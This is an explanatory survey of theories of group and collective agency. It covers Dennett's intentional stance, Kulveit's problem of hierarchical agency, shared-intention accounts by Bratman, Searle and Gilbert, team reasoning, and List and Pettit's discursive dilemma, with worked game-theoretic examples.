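# Coalitions and collective agents as minds

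## What it means to treat a group as one agent

Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists sometimes describe a group of agents as a single agent with its own goals and beliefs. This description often fits a firm. Someone who knows that an airline wants to make money and that it expects fuel prices to rise can predict that it will drop its emptiest routes, without knowing who works there. Many other groups do not fit the description. The best way to predict where a random crowd in a shopping mall will be in five minutes is to consider where each person is heading and how people move through doors and corridors.

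In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, the researcher Jan Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real group agent from a number of agents who happen to be in the same place. Claude supplies the crowd and the corporation as examples, and Kulveit accepts them. His working test, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether it helps to model the collective as an agent.

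### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player traces the electrical energy through the circuits to the resulting move, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player ignores the circuits and follows the program's instructions, assuming nothing breaks. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, from which the player assumes the machine will make the most rational move, given the goals of chess and the information it has about the board, and works out which move that is.

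In the procedure Dennett (1981) describes in *True Believers*, the observer first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, the observer assumes it believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the facts require.

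The observer can easily apply these steps to the airline. Its staff see fuel prices and booking figures, so the observer ascribes knowledge of both to the airline. It needs income to survive, so the observer also ascribes a desire to cover its costs. The observer then predicts that the airline will drop the half-empty route. This prediction is coarse because it leaves open who will sign the order and when, but Dennett thinks such coarseness is a strength. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many finger movements and words, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. Similarly, an airline can drop a route through a board vote or one executive's memo.

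Dennett considers the objection that anything at all passes the test, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. He answers that this ascription gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. His answer matters more for groups than for objects like the lectern, because once a group has acted it is easy to find a goal that fits. If a crowd gathers in a square and then goes home, an observer can say afterwards that it wanted to do that. An ascription counts as evidence only if it is made before the group acts and predicts something the observer did not already know.

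A second worry is that, on this account, whether something is an agent depends on the observer. Dennett came close to accepting this in 1971, when he called the choice of stance pragmatic and defined such systems without claiming that they really have beliefs. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Anyone is free to adopt the strategy or not, he argued, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every particle on Wall Street. They would still miss something real if they did not see that the broker could have placed the same order, with the same effect, using different finger movements.

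Here, an agent is something whose behaviour an observer usefully predicts by ascribing goals and beliefs to it. A group agent is a group of agents that itself meets this definition. Things can meet it to different degrees. Dennett puts a thermostat at the bottom of the scale, with half a dozen "beliefs" at most, and a system ranks higher as it gains more ways of learning about the world and acting on it. A firm with a research department and a legal team ranks well above the thermostat, though it is harder to say how far above.

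The definition also permits more than one good description of the same system. *A phylogeny of agents*, a proposal for a research programme, builds on this with the example of an ant colony, which an economist treats as a market with chemical trails for prices, a biologist as one organism, and a cognitive scientist as a distributed information processor. Its next example is a firm made up entirely of AI systems. In economic terms the firm behaves well, since it obeys market rules and earns money for its shareholders, but when described as one party among many, it contributes to a race that no single firm has a reason to stop. The warning is useful, but the proposal merely asserts that all these models predict the colony well, and the three descriptions pick out different agents only if they lead to different predictions.

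People who apply the stance to organisations also disagree about how much the observer may ignore. Someone predicting a person's behaviour can leave out the neurons. *Explaining collective agency* defends interpreting organisations as agents, but it rejects treating a firm as a black box and leaving out the employees in the same way, on the ground that what individual members believe and intend matters to the explanation. The airline example shows why one might think so, since an observer who learned that the chief executive grew up at the far end of the half-empty route would change the prediction.

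### Upward from members, downward from one mind

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a conversation with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Kulveit slightly changes Dennett's idea. He calls something an agent if its description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" briefly describes what would take an enormous amount of physics to write down.

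That definition doesn't specify a size, so one can ask when cells form an organism, or employees a firm, that is worth treating as an agent. One can also ask when a single mind is better described as several subagents, parts that an observer treats as agents themselves. Kulveit applies the second question to himself. He wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and he also likes good tea and time with his partner. One can imagine a part of him behind each desire, and different ways of governing those parts. In a dictatorship, one part takes control and suppresses the others. In the arrangement he hopes for, each part does better by belonging to the whole.

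As with the lectern, talk of a person's parts is justified only if it predicts something that a single mixed set of desires does not. For example, it might predict that a man will sabotage on Tuesday the plan he made on Monday.

Each place in such a nesting of agents is a level, and "lower" means closer to the smallest parts, not weaker. A village chess club is a level above its members, even though it may have little power to make them attend.

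### Cooperation is not yet group agency

People can behave in the same way without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* presents a case from the philosopher John Searle. It starts to rain in a park, and everyone runs to the one shelter in the middle. They act alike and avoid colliding, but they are not doing anything together. Now suppose the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece for that park. They are now cooperating, and each runs as part of what they are all doing.

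People can share a goal without cooperating, so a shared goal can't be all that distinguishes the dancers from the picnickers. Searle gives the example of business school graduates who have all absorbed Adam Smith's doctrine of the invisible hand. Each sets out to help humanity by pursuing his own profit. They have the same aim and may well know this of one another, but we would not say they are cooperating. People who cooperate also don't have to agree on much. Representatives of rival parties can pass a law together when each acts for reasons the other finds unacceptable, and they may share only the aim of passing it.

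Being one agent is also different from sharing a goal. The encyclopedia's example is the space race, in which the United States funds physics in order to beat the Soviet Union. A graduate student who takes the money researches rockets, teaches undergraduates and thinks about his mortgage, but doesn't care about the Soviet Union. If the United States is an agent, it has a goal that a contributing member does not hold. Conversely, two friends who carry a sofa upstairs share a goal and cooperate closely, but an observer who knows what each of them wants gains nothing by treating the pair as a third agent.

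A parliament counts as an agent in Dennett's sense if the goals we ascribe to it help us predict what it does next. Stoutland (2008) points out that only a parliament can pass a law and only a corporation can declare a stock dividend, and concludes that only social agents can do or intend such things. The observation is right, but an action that requires a group doesn't make the group an agent in Dennett's sense. It takes two people to fight a duel, and nobody ascribes beliefs to the pair.

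### Coalitions, payoffs and utilities

In the ordinary sense, a coalition is a group of agents who act together under an agreement, explicit or not, while keeping interests of their own. In cooperative game theory, a coalition is only a set of players *S*, and the theorist assigns each set a number *v*(*S*), the payoff its members can secure by working together. The main question is how the members should divide this payoff.

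Suppose any two of three musicians can earn 300 a night as a duo, and all three can earn 480 as a trio. If the trio splits the money equally, each gets 160, so any two together get 320 and no pair has a reason to leave. If the trio earned only 420, some pair could earn more by leaving, however the trio split the money. The three shares would have to total at least 450 to keep every pair content.

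This is a useful way to study who will join whom. But the set of two musicians has no beliefs and no goals beyond the sum that its members divide, and it counts as a coalition even if the two never meet. A coalition treated as a mind, by contrast, has an agenda, meaning goals it acts on, and that agenda may persist after every member has been replaced.

Decision theorists have a stricter idea of an agent than Dennett's. An expected utility maximiser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose a bakery can either take a certain profit of £40,000 or accept a gamble with an even chance of £100,000 and an even chance of nothing. The gamble pays £50,000 on average. But the bakery badly needs the first £40,000, so its utilities are 0 for nothing, 60 for £40,000 and 100 for £100,000. The gamble scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5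 × 0 = 50, against 60 for the certain profit, so the bakery takes the £40,000. It would gamble only if the chance of success rose above 60 per cent.

The arithmetic rests on a condition called the independence axiom. If two plans have a possible outcome in common, with the same probability, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. In symbols, an agent that prefers *A* to *B* should also prefer *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* to *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for any *C* and any probability *p* above zero. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a flood will close the bakery whichever option it picks. Since the flood would cost the same either way, the bakery should choose as it did before. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences obey this axiom, together with some milder conditions, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. *Why Subagents?*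 summarises the usual case for modelling real systems this way, which relies on theorems that a system that doesn't maximise some utility function either wastes resources or lets others exploit it.

The independence axiom can conflict with a group's concern for fairness among its members. If two sisters inherit one violin and their family thinks it equally good for either to have it, the axiom implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving the violin to the elder. Many families would say the toss is better because it gives both sisters a chance. A group that values fairness in this way does not maximise expected utility over who gets what, though it may still be a perfectly predictable agent.

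### Kulveit's problem

Game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two people or two states. Kulveit argues that nothing comparable exists for the relation between an agent and its parts when those parts are agents too. He calls this the problem of hierarchical agency and sets three requirements for a theory that would solve it.

The objects at every level must be of the same type so that the theory is scale-free, meaning that it describes a firm in the same terms as an employee. Much existing work doesn't meet this requirement. Kulveit told Filan that in social choice theory, the study of how votes and preferences combine, the inputs are individuals but the output is typically something like a contract. A contract cannot then join with other contracts and vote. In the conversation with Claude, cooperative game theory is said to have the same problem, because it treats players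 and coalitions as different kinds of object.

The theory must also be rich enough to describe real cases. Kulveit wants it to cover conflicts between levels, beliefs that a whole and its parts do not share, and goals that one level has about another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. His hardest case is the cult, whose members lose some of their agency to the group but approve of what they are doing. Their utility functions match the cult's aims, so a description based on those functions shows no conflict. A well-functioning family, by contrast, gives its members more power to act than they would have alone. The theory needs to distinguish these two cases, since this difference is what most people want to know about either group.

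Lastly, the objects must represent intentionality, meaning goals and beliefs. Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing a world into an agent's options and its environment's, suit actions better than beliefs or goals. He has more hope for active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and either corrects the prediction or acts to make it true. Beliefs and goals are the same type of thing in this theory, but he concedes that its mathematics is unfinished. He also praises models of markets in which the traders and the market influence each other.

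Kulveit's motive comes from AI alignment. A model that learns to be both helpful and harmless may resemble a set of parts with different aims, and he wants to define what would make a settlement among them fair, or a whole kind to its parts. He hopes to follow the example of game theory, which gave exact meanings to loose words such as "cooperation" and "threat". He does not claim to have such a theory, and cells, people and states might have too little in common for one set of equations to be useful.

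### Five views and three disputes

There are at least five views of how several wills become one. Some philosophers hold that a group's will consists in the intentions of its members, suitably related to one another. Others hold that a group can have a mind of its own, with judgements that its members reject. A third view, based on an argument from decision theory, is that a coalition of rational agents will end up acting as a single utility maximiser. Richard Ngo's coalitional agency is an opposing view, in which the coalition keeps its members' interests separate. The fifth view is that a single mind is already a coalition, so the puzzle about groups also arises within each member.

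The sharpest disagreements in this area concern three questions. The first is how to tell whether a group acts as one agent. Researchers have proposed formal tests for this. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that treating groups as agents doesn't help predict their behavior at all, because members who misreport their beliefs can lead the group to form false ones. The second question is how a group's agenda comes to differ from those of its members, even when nobody intends it. The third is whether trust and cooperation are more reliable at lower levels, among cells or persons, than among the groups they make up.

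## The view that a group's will consists in its members' intentions

Philosophers who hold this view accept that people can act together as a group, as when a quartet plays Haydn or a couple paints a house. But on this view only the members have intentions, and the group's will is just those intentions when they fit together in the right way.

### The case against an extra mind

Searle takes for granted that society consists only of individuals and that all consciousness is in individual brains. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, agrees and adds that a state is mental only if it is conscious or tends to produce conscious states. He grants that a group could conceivably be conscious but sees no reason to think that any group is.

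This argument won't persuade followers of Dennett, who hold that a firm has goals if ascribing goals to it predicts what it does. An argument from explanation is more persuasive. If we discover that a puppeteer controls everything a puppet does, we stop crediting the puppet with a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to groups. If the members' attitudes explain all of a group's rational behaviour, we have no reason to think the group has a mind of its own. We can still say, as shorthand, that the airline wants to cut costs. The individualist then has to show that members' intentions do explain what groups do.

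Ordinary grammar seems to count against the individualist. In "I sang the national anthem", the word "I" picks out the singer, so in "We sang the national anthem", the word "we" ought to pick out a singer too, namely a group. Ludwig answers that the plural sentence has two readings, neither of which mentions a group agent. Leaving out some detail, they are:

- Separately: (∀*x* among us)(∃*e*)(*e* is a singing of the anthem, and *x* is an agent of *e*)
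- Together: (∃*e*)(*e* is a singing of the anthem, and (∀*x* among us) *x* is an agent of *e*)

"We sang" can mean that each of us sang separately, or that there was one singing to which each of us contributed. "Everyone loves someone" is ambiguous in the same way. Neither reading of "We sang" requires a group agent, so the analysis removes an argument for group agents, though it doesn't show that there are none. A thousand households can poison a lake together in the second sense without anyone intending it, so the individualist still needs an account of what it is to do something together on purpose.

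### Bratman's shared intention

The best-known account, set out in Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), begins with one person's plans. In his example, he plans to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan commits him to buying a ticket and rules out going to Paris instead, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. A rational planner fills in the details of such plans in time, keeps the plans consistent with one another and doesn't reconsider them without new information. Bratman argues that the same three demands, applied to intentions with the right content, are enough to produce cooperation.

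His account has five conditions. Suppose Nora and Tom are going to paint their house. Each must intend that they paint it, not just intend to do some painting. Here "they paint it" must not imply cooperation, so it would also be true of two people who painted different walls independently. Otherwise the definition would be circular.

Each must also intend that the house get painted partly because the other intends it. Bratman uses this condition to exclude travellers who each plan to get them both to Boston by throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Nora has to want Tom to take part as someone who himself intends to get the house painted.

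Their more detailed plans must mesh as well. If Nora plans to paint the house green all over and Tom plans to paint it purple all over, they don't yet share an intention. The plans needn't be identical, though. If Nora cares only about the colour and Tom only about the price, a cheap green paint will suit both. They must also intend their plans to mesh, rather than leave this to luck, and must respond to each other as they go, so that Tom starts on the back wall when he sees Nora at the front.

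Next, each person's intention must depend on the other's. Nora will keep hers as long as Tom keeps his, and will drop it if he drops his. This could be because painting alone would be miserable, because the job needs someone to hold the ladder, or because they have promised each other. Finally, all this must be largely out in the open, so that each can know it about the other.

Suppose Tom can't lift the ladder. Nora intends that they paint the house by way of Tom's doing his part, so she would be irrational not to help him, just as Bratman would be irrational never to buy his ticket. For the same reason, she shouldn't lend the ladder to a neighbour that weekend. Their reasons for painting may differ, as when she loves green and he wants to sell the house. Their cooperation follows from what each intends and from the ordinary standards of rational planning, with no group mind to direct it.

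The philosopher David Velleman raised a difficulty about the first step. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, and Nora can't settle what Tom does. Bratman replies that she can intend that they paint if she can predict that Tom will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers. Similarly, I can intend to tan on the beach this afternoon if I have good reason to expect sun. This reply works well once both are committed, but it explains less about how they become committed. If Nora's attitude is "I will if you will" and Tom's is the same, they can both do nothing without either going back on anything.

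Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, and he allows that other mechanisms might also make joint action possible. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) describe bottlenose dolphins off the Florida Keys that take different roles when they hunt. One whistles and then drives the fish towards a line of others, which wait and catch them in the air. Bratman's caution is wise, because it would take a good deal of evidence to show that a dolphin intends the hunt to proceed through meshing subplans.

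### Searle's we-intentions

Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, agrees with Bratman that there are no group minds but denies that individual intentions can combine to form a collective one. In one of his examples, Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours in the ingredients. Suppose Smith is pouring without a thought for Jones, who takes the chance to stir. Each does his part on purpose and a sauce results, but they have not made it together. Searle concludes that two real collaborators each have a special kind of intention, which Jones could express as "we are making the sauce by means of my stirring". He treats this we-intention as primitive, meaning that no combination of "I intend" and beliefs about other people is equivalent to it.

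A we-intention is still in one person's head. Someone could have one while pushing what he takes to be your stalled car, even if you are only leaning on the bumper to stretch your calves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports that most people in the debate accept some version of the claims that only individuals have collective intentions and that these do not reduce to individual intentions.

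Ludwig doubts that acting together involves a special kind of intention. If you are pushing a car and a stranger joins in, you come to believe new things and to intend that the two of you push it, but it is hard to believe that your intention has changed in kind. He also describes three inmates of separate asylums, each of whom dreams that an angel has assigned him or her a part in a plot to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. All three escape, set their charges without meeting and, by coincidence, bring down the bridge on the same afternoon. Each meets Searle's requirements, but they do not intentionally destroy the bridge together, because they lack the connections that Bratman's conditions supply. Searle is right that intending one's own part is not enough, but "I intend that we paint the house" already goes beyond that without a new kind of mental state.

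### What obligation adds

Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, asks what it takes for two people walking side by side to be out on a walk together. It isn't enough for Jack and Sue each to want to go on walking beside the other, since each may suspect that the other would rather be alone. Gilbert thinks that something is still missing even when their wishes are common knowledge, and even when Jack announces, "My goal right now is to go on walking in your company", and Sue replies in kind.

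If Jack and Sue are out on a walk together and Jack draws ahead, Sue can call out that he'll have to slow down, and both will understand that she is entitled to rebuke him. If they merely have the same goal and know it, she can predict that he will slow down and think him foolish if he doesn't, but she has no standing to complain. In Gilbert's view, Jack's obligation to slow down isn't prudential, because it doesn't rest on what he wants. It isn't moral either, because people could recognise it without having the concept of moral duty.

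Gilbert traces the obligation to a joint commitment. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and once both have done so, in conditions of common knowledge, the commitment binds both at once. Because they made it together, neither can cancel it alone. In an exchange of promises, by contrast, each party binds himself separately. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, uses joint commitment to define a collective goal. *G* is the collective goal of *A* and *B* when they are jointly committed to endorse *G* "as a body", that is, to act so that between them they resemble a single person who has that goal. The parties can also agree on terms that let either of them leave at will. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they agree to walk together for as long as it suits them both, she can stop whenever she likes.

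The consequences are clearest in a case where Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but each has privately decided not to get there. Marta intends to start a quarrel halfway, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that they are still walking to the bank together and that getting there is still their collective goal, though neither now has it as a personal goal. Bratman's conditions would no longer hold, because neither intends that they reach the bank. Yet for the first half of the journey, the agreed goal predicts their behaviour better than their private wishes do. Someone who knew only those wishes would expect them to turn round at once, but they walk on, each waiting for an excuse.

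Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he denies that they must. His counterexamples include people who share an intention to torture someone and people whose partner deceived them into taking part. He also imagines a string quartet whose members all insist that they owe one another nothing. They can still play together, because each intends that they play the piece by fitting their parts together, and each has the skill to follow the others. Gilbert replies to the immoral cases that the obligations she describes aren't moral ones. On her view, marauders have the standing to demand that a lazy accomplice do his share, though they ought not to make that demand.

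Gilbert's account faces other objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether joint commitment explains the obligations or merely renames them, and notes a charge of circularity, since expressing readiness to one another may already be something people do together. Many also find it too strict to say that nobody may leave a joint activity without permission. In her defense, Gilbert argues that her account, with one clause, is simpler than Bratman's, with five. *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* (Smith 2015) also questions whether Bratman's theory is more economical than hers.

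The quartet is a convincing counterexample to the claim that acting together requires obligation. But the case of Marta and José shows that an obligation can outlast an intention. A Bratman-style shared intention lapses when one party changes their mind, while a joint commitment stays in force until both agree to end it. Gilbert calls people who are bound in this way a plural subject, "a pool of wills" dedicated as one to a goal. This makes her a borderline individualist, and Ludwig counts her among those who accept group agents.

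### Team reasoning

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, think that Bratman and Searle misidentify what makes an intention collective. In one of their games, two people come into conflict over a resource. If both offer to share it, each gets 2. If one demands all of it and the other backs down, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If both demand it, they fight and each loses 5. Suppose everyone knows that the person who arrives first always demands the resource and the latecomer always yields. Each then does what is best for her given what the other will do, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Each one's intention also depends on the other's, and all of this is common knowledge, so Gold and Sugden argue that the core of Bratman's account would count this stand-off as a case of shared intention.

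Bratman can fairly answer that Nora would help Tom with the ladder, whereas the first comer would be just as pleased if the latecomer fell asleep. Gold and Sugden object that this answer relies on an unexplained idea of cooperation. They propose to classify an intention by the reasoning that produces it instead, and to call it collective if it comes from asking "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?"

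In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. If both choose High, each gets 2. If both choose Low, each gets 1. Otherwise they get nothing. It seems obvious that they should choose High, but this is hard to derive from the standard theory, in which each player looks for the best reply to the other's choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses High. Choosing High is then worth 2*p* on average and choosing Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better only if *p* is more than one third. To find *p*, a player has to work out what the other will do, but the other is trying to work out what she will do, and so on without end. If both expect Low, Low is the best reply for both, so the theory allows (Low, Low) as well as (High, High).

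A player can't conclude that her partner will choose High just because it has the higher payoff. High is better for the partner only if he expects her to choose it too, which is what is in doubt. If she treats his choice as a coin toss, High is worth 1 on average and Low is worth a half, so she chooses High. But this assumes that her partner isn't thinking, and two rational players who know each other to be rational can't both assume that. The puzzle also remains if each player cares equally about both payoffs, because this only changes the values from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2.

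The economist Michael Bacharach proposed, as a solution, that players sometimes reason as members of a team. Such a player works out which combination of choices would be best for the team, then does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best of the four combinations is (High, High), so she chooses High. *Theories of Team Agency* sets this out as an explicit inference from premises about the situation and the agents' goals to a conclusion about what to do. The regress never starts, because she can rank the pairs of choices without first guessing what her partner will choose. She does need some reason to think that her partner is reasoning in the same way.

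The prisoner's dilemma is harder, because each player can gain by leaving the team. In Gold and Sugden's version, two people fish the same waters for two seasons. If both take a moderate catch in the first season, each gets 3. If both take a large one, each gets 2. If only one takes a large catch, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each does better by taking the large catch. A team that wants the highest total compares the totals of 6, 5 and 4, and tells both members to fish moderately. Team reasoning fits at least some people's behavior better than the standard theory does. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* notes that many people cooperate in real life, though game theory doesn't predict that rational players will cooperate in a game played once.

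A team should also allow for members who fail to reason as members, and one version of Bacharach's theory does. Suppose that each fisher reasons as a team member with probability *w* and otherwise takes the large catch. With the payoffs above, moderation always raises the total by 1, so team members should fish moderately whatever *w* is. But if the payoff of a fisher who is moderate alone falls from 1 to −5, the expected total when team members fish moderately is 6*w*² − 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 4(1 − *w*)², compared with 4 if everyone takes the large catch. Moderation is then better only if *w* is above five sixths, so when a fisher who is moderate alone loses a lot, even a loyal team member should sometimes take the large catch for the team's sake.

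Bacharach thought that whether people take up the team's standpoint depends on how they see the problem. Someone who notices that she and another person have a common interest, and that they may fail to achieve it by reasoning separately, tends to start thinking in terms of "we" without calculating that she would gain by doing so. Sugden puts more weight on assurance. On his view, a member has reason to do her part only if she can be confident that the others will do theirs. Neither account shows that the fisher who asks "What should I do?" has made a mistake, since he ends up with 4 if the other is moderate. Team reasoning explains why cooperation makes sense to people who already think as a group, but not whether they have reason to start thinking that way. It also doesn't determine how large the group is. Two fishers who reason as a team may still treat the next village as a rival, and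 experiments on trust between groups have some bearing on this possibility.

### Members who neither know nor care

Nora and Tom, Jack and Sue, and the two fishers can each keep track of their partner. But a man who packs boxes for a large retailer might never have heard of its plan to drive a rival out of business, and might not care if he had. He wouldn't intend that the retailer beat its rival, his plans wouldn't mesh with the finance director's, and little about the plan would be out in the open. Bratman says his conditions become more complicated in larger groups, and he sets those groups aside.

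The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro studied large enterprises under the name "massively shared agency". He objected that theorists had considered only activities such as singing duets, in which nobody has authority over anybody else, while large enterprises depend on authority. On his account, someone designs a plan for the group, and the members need only accept it in the thin sense that each does his part and lets the others do theirs. Managers fill in the details and settle disputes. A packer meets this standard by packing the items listed on his screen, however bored or resentful he is.

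Gilbert's theory can be extended in a similar way. People may express their readiness to be bound by whatever a particular person among them decides, even if they don't know one another. The packer might then, by signing a contract, become party to goals he has never heard of. Gilbert does not insist that every large population is a social group in her sense, and in 1990 she doubted whether the people of the United States clearly formed one.

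Ludwig's reply is about cases in which one person acts for everyone. When a spokesperson announces a merger, only she speaks, but the firm has announced it. In 2007 he had pointed out that a person can bring about an event by doing something that constitutes it, as a chair adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. His later account of proxy agency builds on this idea. The spokesperson's words count as the firm's announcement because people accept a rule that gives her this role, and the members contribute by accepting it. This account does not require the group itself to be a speaker. It also implies that most members contribute very little, and a new employee may contribute only by not objecting.

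Some of what a group does depends on people outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brian Epstein's example of a body that can act only after a sergeant at arms, who isn't a member, has convened it.

These replies preserve the claim that only individuals have intentions, but they shift much of the explanation from members' intentions to the rules and offices that connect members. Interviewing the packers, for example, would do little to help someone predict what the retailer will do. Butterfill (2025) argues that the rival theories of shared intention are each correct about different cases, and notes that Bratman, like List and Pettit, reduces shared intentions to individual ones in small, informal interactions. An individualist could still say that the directors are a small group who share an intention in Bratman's sense, and that everyone else carries it out. That answer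 is harder to defend if the board's voting rules can commit it to a conclusion that no director accepts. List and Pettit base their argument for group agents on this possibility.

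## The view that a group can have a mind of its own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a board can reach a judgement that every director rejects, and that this judgement is the board's own. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above their individual members. Their argument starts from a puzzle about courts with more than one judge, which legal scholars noticed in the 1980s.

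### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. According to legal doctrine, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour would breach a contract of that kind. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a case in which the judges hold these opinions:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
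|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the judges has made a mistake in reasoning. Judge 1 thinks there was a valid contract and the defendant kept it. Judge 2 thinks the contract was invalid, but that the defendant would have breached it if it had been valid. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it will declare that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable.

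The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant goes free by two votes to one. Or it could vote only on the contract and the breach and draw the conclusion that follows, in which case he is liable. List and Pettit call these the conclusion-driven and premise-driven approaches. Legal scholars had concentrated on the choice between them, but List and Pettit think the more important lesson is that perfectly rational people who decide each question by majority can end up with an irrational set of judgements.

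They call this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for what it decides. The questions can come up at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September not to cut other spending. Every member may want a balanced budget and have a consistent plan for one, but the party has made promises that it can't keep while balancing the budget.

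### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem, because List and Pettit proved that no rule can satisfy together four conditions that each look reasonable.

The condition of universal domain requires the rule to work for every combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are rational. A group can't know in advance how its members will disagree, so a rule that works only for some disagreements isn't much use.

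Anonymity, which most people expect of a fair vote, requires that the result stay the same if the members swap opinions with one another. The result can depend on how many members support a proposal, but not on which ones.

Systematicity requires the group's judgement on each proposition to depend only on what the members think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. So if exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither. The condition is attractive because it gives the members direct control over the group's view on every question and treats all questions alike. List and Pettit concede that it is more controversial than universal domain and anonymity.

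Collective rationality requires the group's judgements to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. This means that for each proposition it considers, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation, but not both, and that it accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from those it has accepted. Otherwise its judgements can't guide what it does, since a court officer, for example, can't both collect damages and not collect them.

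The proof for three members is short. Let *P* be the proposition that there was a valid contract and *Q* the proposition that the defendant's behaviour would breach it. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the court's judgement on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. In the table, two judges accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*), the claim that they aren't both true. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because *P* and *Q* together entail *P* ∧ *Q*. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept *P* ∧ *Q*, since it has not accepted the negation. But *P* ∧ *Q* entails *P*, which the court has not accepted.

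This proof does not assume majority voting, so a rule that requires two thirds of the votes fails too. For a larger odd number of members, List and Pettit add pairs of people in which one person accepts both *P* and *Q* and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so they remain equally supported. With an even number, some pattern of opinions gives *P* ∧ *Q* and its negation equal support, and the group must again accept both or neither.

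Preferences raise similar difficulties, since majority votes over three or more options can produce cycles. In a review of *Group Agency*, Tuomela notes that a generalisation of the theorem entails Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining preferences.

### What a group can give up

Tuomela also reports that any three of the four conditions are compatible, so a group that wants to keep making decisions has to choose which one to relax.

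A group can give up universal domain if its members' opinions are orderly enough. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle is then always on the winning side of a majority vote, so the group ends up with that person's opinions, which are consistent. The three judges can't form such a line. Judge 2 is alone in rejecting the contract, Judge 1 is alone on the breach, and Judge 3 is alone on liability, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. Discussion might order a group's opinions in this way, but the members can't count on it.

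A group can give up anonymity by letting one person decide. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies do something like this, because their directors have implicit authority to keep the body's positions coherent, at least until the shareholders revolt. But if one director's opinions always prevail, an observer can use those opinions to explain the company's actions without assuming a group mind.

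A group can also leave some questions open. Suppose there are *k* propositions to vote on, counting each proposition and its negation as one, and the group accepts a proposition only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do. Its judgements will then be consistent. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members dissent from any one accepted proposition, so the dissenters from all of them can't include everyone. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts, and that member is consistent. But with three propositions the threshold is more than two thirds, which for a court of three means unanimity. The judges in the table would decide nothing. List and Pettit expect that such a rule would leave most groups unable to get anything done.

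*Group Agency* recommends giving up systematicity instead. The members choose some propositions as premises, vote only on those, and let the group accept whatever follows. As long as the premises are logically independent, the vote can't produce an inconsistent result. Under this premise-driven approach, the court finds the defendant liable although two of the three judges think he isn't.

Taking a majority vote on each premise can also produce a conclusion that nobody accepts. List and Pettit imagine a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will give it up if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. In a company of three, one worker doubts only that the guard would work, another doubts only that the danger is serious, and the last doubts only that they can bear the loss.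 Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the company gives up the pay rise, even though all three workers think it should not because each doubts one of the premises.

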